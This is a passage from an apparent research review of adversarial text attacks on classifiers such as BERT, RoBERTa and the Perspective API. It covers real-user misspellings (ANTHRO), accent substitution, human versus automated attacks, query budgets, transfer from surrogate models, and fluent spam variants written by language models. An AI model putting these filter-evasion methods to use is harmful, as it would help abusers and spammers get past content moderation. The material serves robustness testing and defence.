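*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared machine-made misspellings with what people write online. The researchers used three attack programs to generate as many misspellings of offensive words as possible, then searched for those misspellings in real comments. For Reddit, they used five common offensive words and counted a misspelling only if at least 50 different people had used it. For news sites, they used over 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

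| Source of misspellings | Found on Reddit (%) | Found in news comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6 | 7.1 |
| VIPER | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| DeepWordBug | 0 | 0.27 |
| ANTHRO | 82.4 | 55.7 |

ANTHRO, Le and colleagues' own method, collects spellings from over 18 million sentences that people wrote online, so its lead comes partly from its design. The other methods' low figures are more informative. People stretch words ("diiirty"), hyphenate them ("de-pres-sion") or spell them by sound ("republikan") without following a fixed set of rules, and the four edits that Pruthi and colleagues allowed don't cover the last two.

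To find such variants, ANTHRO gives each word a code based on how it sounds, treating look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same. It then groups words that share a code and differ by only a few characters. This produced more than 600,000 misspellings. To attack a classifier, ANTHRO searches much as TextFooler does but takes its replacements from this collection.

Using only spellings that people had written didn't make the attack much weaker. Against BERT, ANTHRO succeeded on 71% to 82% of texts across three tasks involving toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, compared with 76% to 94% for TextBugger. Against RoBERTa, ANTHRO did better than TextBugger on all three tasks, succeeding on 78% to 93% of texts compared with 72% to 87%. The RoBERTa model distinguished capital letters from lowercase and the BERT model didn't, so ANTHRO had more usable spellings against RoBERTa.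 In tests with readers, ANTHRO's texts preserved meaning better than TextBugger's and looked more like human writing.

VIPER, an attack that replaces letters with accented ones, shows why a test should include the whole system. It fooled the unprotected RoBERTa classifier on 99% to 100% of texts, but only 5% to 17% after Le and colleagues added a step that removes accents before classification. ANTHRO still succeeded on 77% to 94% after the same step. Testing only the unprotected classifier would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for any service that removes accents first.

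*NoisyHate* (2023) uses misspellings from real users to build a test set for content-moderation models. These are more realistic than random letter changes, but once a filter blocks a familiar spelling, people who want to evade it have a reason to invent another. A fixed test set can therefore measure how well a filter handles known tricks, but not how well it will handle new ones.

### People against attack programs

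In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 crowdworkers to do by hand what attack programs do automatically. Each worker tried to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel four film reviews. They could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its confidence after each change.

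Without the rules on meaning and grammar, workers changed the label of 86% of the reviews. With the rules, they succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results. In the table, "kept sentiment" refers to successful attacks only. The next column is the product of the two preceding percentages, an estimate of the share of reviews with a valid success. The estimate is rough because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

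| Attacker | Changed the label (%) | Kept sentiment (%) | Valid successes, estimated (%) | Queries per success | More grammar errors than the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 28 | 11 | 34.7 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2 | 86 | 33 | 3,558 | 37.1 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 35 | 293 | 92.4 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 92 | 515 | 56.5 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 82 | 140,956 | 22.4 |

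Although the workers were explicitly told to preserve the meaning, over 40% of their successful texts did not keep the original sentiment, a higher share than for any of the programs. Their successful texts were about as natural as the programs', with no statistically significant difference. One worker changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest", which made the classifier label a scathing review positive, though readers still rated it as clearly negative.

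TextFooler does much better here than in the meaning ratings of Morris and colleagues, partly because these readers judged only the overall sentiment. One badly chosen word can also matter little in a long review. BAE, for example, did much worse in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where all the texts were short.

Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but the figure of 11 leaves out the runs used to highlight important words, which require one run for every word. The workers also saw a confidence score, which an ordinary user of a filter wouldn't see. They were slow, averaging 111 minutes for the four reviews, with wide variation. People's efficiency with queries is useful when a service limits the number of tries, but a program is much faster when it doesn't.

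The workers had to follow the program's rules, which real attackers don't have to do. In a practice round where they could write a review from scratch, they fooled the classifier about 80% of the time. That is closer to the spammer's position, but Mozes and colleagues didn't analyse those texts further, so some of the apparent successes may have been invalid.

### How many tries does an attack need?

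Robust accuracy doesn't depend on how hard an error is to find. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the allowed changes to a message gets it past a filter. The filter's robust accuracy on that message is zero, just as it would be if half the changes worked. An attacker who picks changes independently at random would notice a big difference. If a share *p* of changes succeeds, his chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

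$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Tries | 1 in 10,000 changes works | 1 in 100 changes works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

A service that blocks an account after ten rejected messages would stop this attacker 99.9% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where a site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited image. A robust accuracy of zero may exaggerate the danger to such services.

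This offers little comfort, partly because errors are often far more common than 1 in 10,000. The RobTest experiments on film reviews tried at least 100 versions of each review, and changing 5% of the characters at random produced an error on roughly 60% of the reviews. If only 1 in 10,000 versions had worked, 100 tries would have produced an error on about 1% of them. Gilmer and colleagues found something similar with images of handwritten digits. They drew random lines across the images, and a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes made an error after a median of only six queries.

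Attackers also don't have to search at random. If the model's scores help an attacker find changes that work 1 time in 100 (the right-hand column of the table), 100 tries are as likely to succeed as 10,000 random ones. In Goodfellow's extreme example from image classification, a single gradient calculation finds an error that random sampling would essentially never hit. Hiding the scores makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it, since ROCKET succeeded without them.

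Published attacks that make fewer queries may also succeed less often, so query counts should be read alongside success rates. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) note that an attack should make few queries to avoid detection. Their punctuation attack on a film-review classifier used an average of 75 queries and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 17.4%. SememePSO reduced accuracy to 7% but used almost 5,000 queries.

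With transfer, an attacker can make 10,000 tries on a surrogate model that he runs himself, and the target's operator will see none of them. Suppose he finds ten changes that fool the surrogate and each has a 30% chance of fooling the target. If those chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will work. In practice, the substitutions that Enhos and colleagues collected from one classifier for their dictionary attack worked almost as well on a similar one. Transfer is less reliable between models with different weaknesses, such as the recent language models in the pseudo-word experiments.

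Attackers can also share a successful change, so one person may need thousands of tries to find it, but others can then use it on their first. Sharing favours the attackers until the defender notices. It then favours the defender, who can collect examples of the trick and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask who moves first and whether the game repeats. A single worst-case score doesn't account for this. It would help if testers also reported how many texts an attack had succeeded on after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries when the attacker sees only the model's final label.

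### What a test result implies about security

Carlini and colleagues agree that limits on small changes don't match real threats, but they still defend testing within them. A model that can't resist an adversary with few options will almost certainly fail against one with more. This follows directly from the definition of robust accuracy. If *A* is the tested perturbation set and *B* is a larger set that contains it, then for the same texts

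$$R_B \le R_A$$

A model that scores low on a synonym test is also vulnerable to any attacker who can make the same substitutions and more. A high score doesn't show that the model can withstand someone who adds a paragraph or rewrites the message. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best defenses against small changes to images had come from training directly against those changes, and that these defenses seemed not to work against other kinds of attack. They suggest that testers hold back some types of change during training and test on those. AddSent supports this advice, since training on its examples failed when the distractor was moved to the front of the passage.

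The inequality compares only two attackers of one model on one set of texts, and the spam results show why this limit matters. A low score for a film-review classifier is not a reliable guide to how a spam filter will perform, even if both use BERT. The score also does not show that an attacker will find the error, or would bother to look for it when something simpler works. Chen and colleagues cite security research in which the people behind illicit online promotions used only simple methods, not the complicated ones from the image literature.

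The best evidence that these weaknesses affect a working service comes from Le and colleagues. They tested the Perspective API, a widely used service that rates comments for toxicity, on misspellings they had collected from real users, and report that its precision fell to 12%. A program chose where to put the misspellings, so the result shows what a determined attacker could do, not how often the service failed in everyday use. The result dates from 2022, and the service may have changed since.

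Newer work has not settled how well live spam filters would withstand attacks. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked six deep-learning spam detectors by changing characters, words and sentences and by using AI-generated paragraphs. They found the detectors vulnerable on real-world datasets, but these were research models, and a mail provider can also check who sent a message and react when recipients report it. Attacks on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests are a separate field with its own tests.

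Language models may have changed what attackers can do more than what filters can do. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* notes that its human study predates the recent surge in these models, whose fluent text may look far less suspicious. Older attacks had to damage a message to disguise it, and readers often noticed. Someone with a language model can ask for a hundred fluent versions of an advertisement and send whichever ones get through. These versions need not be small edits of an existing email, so a test that only edits existing emails would miss most of them.
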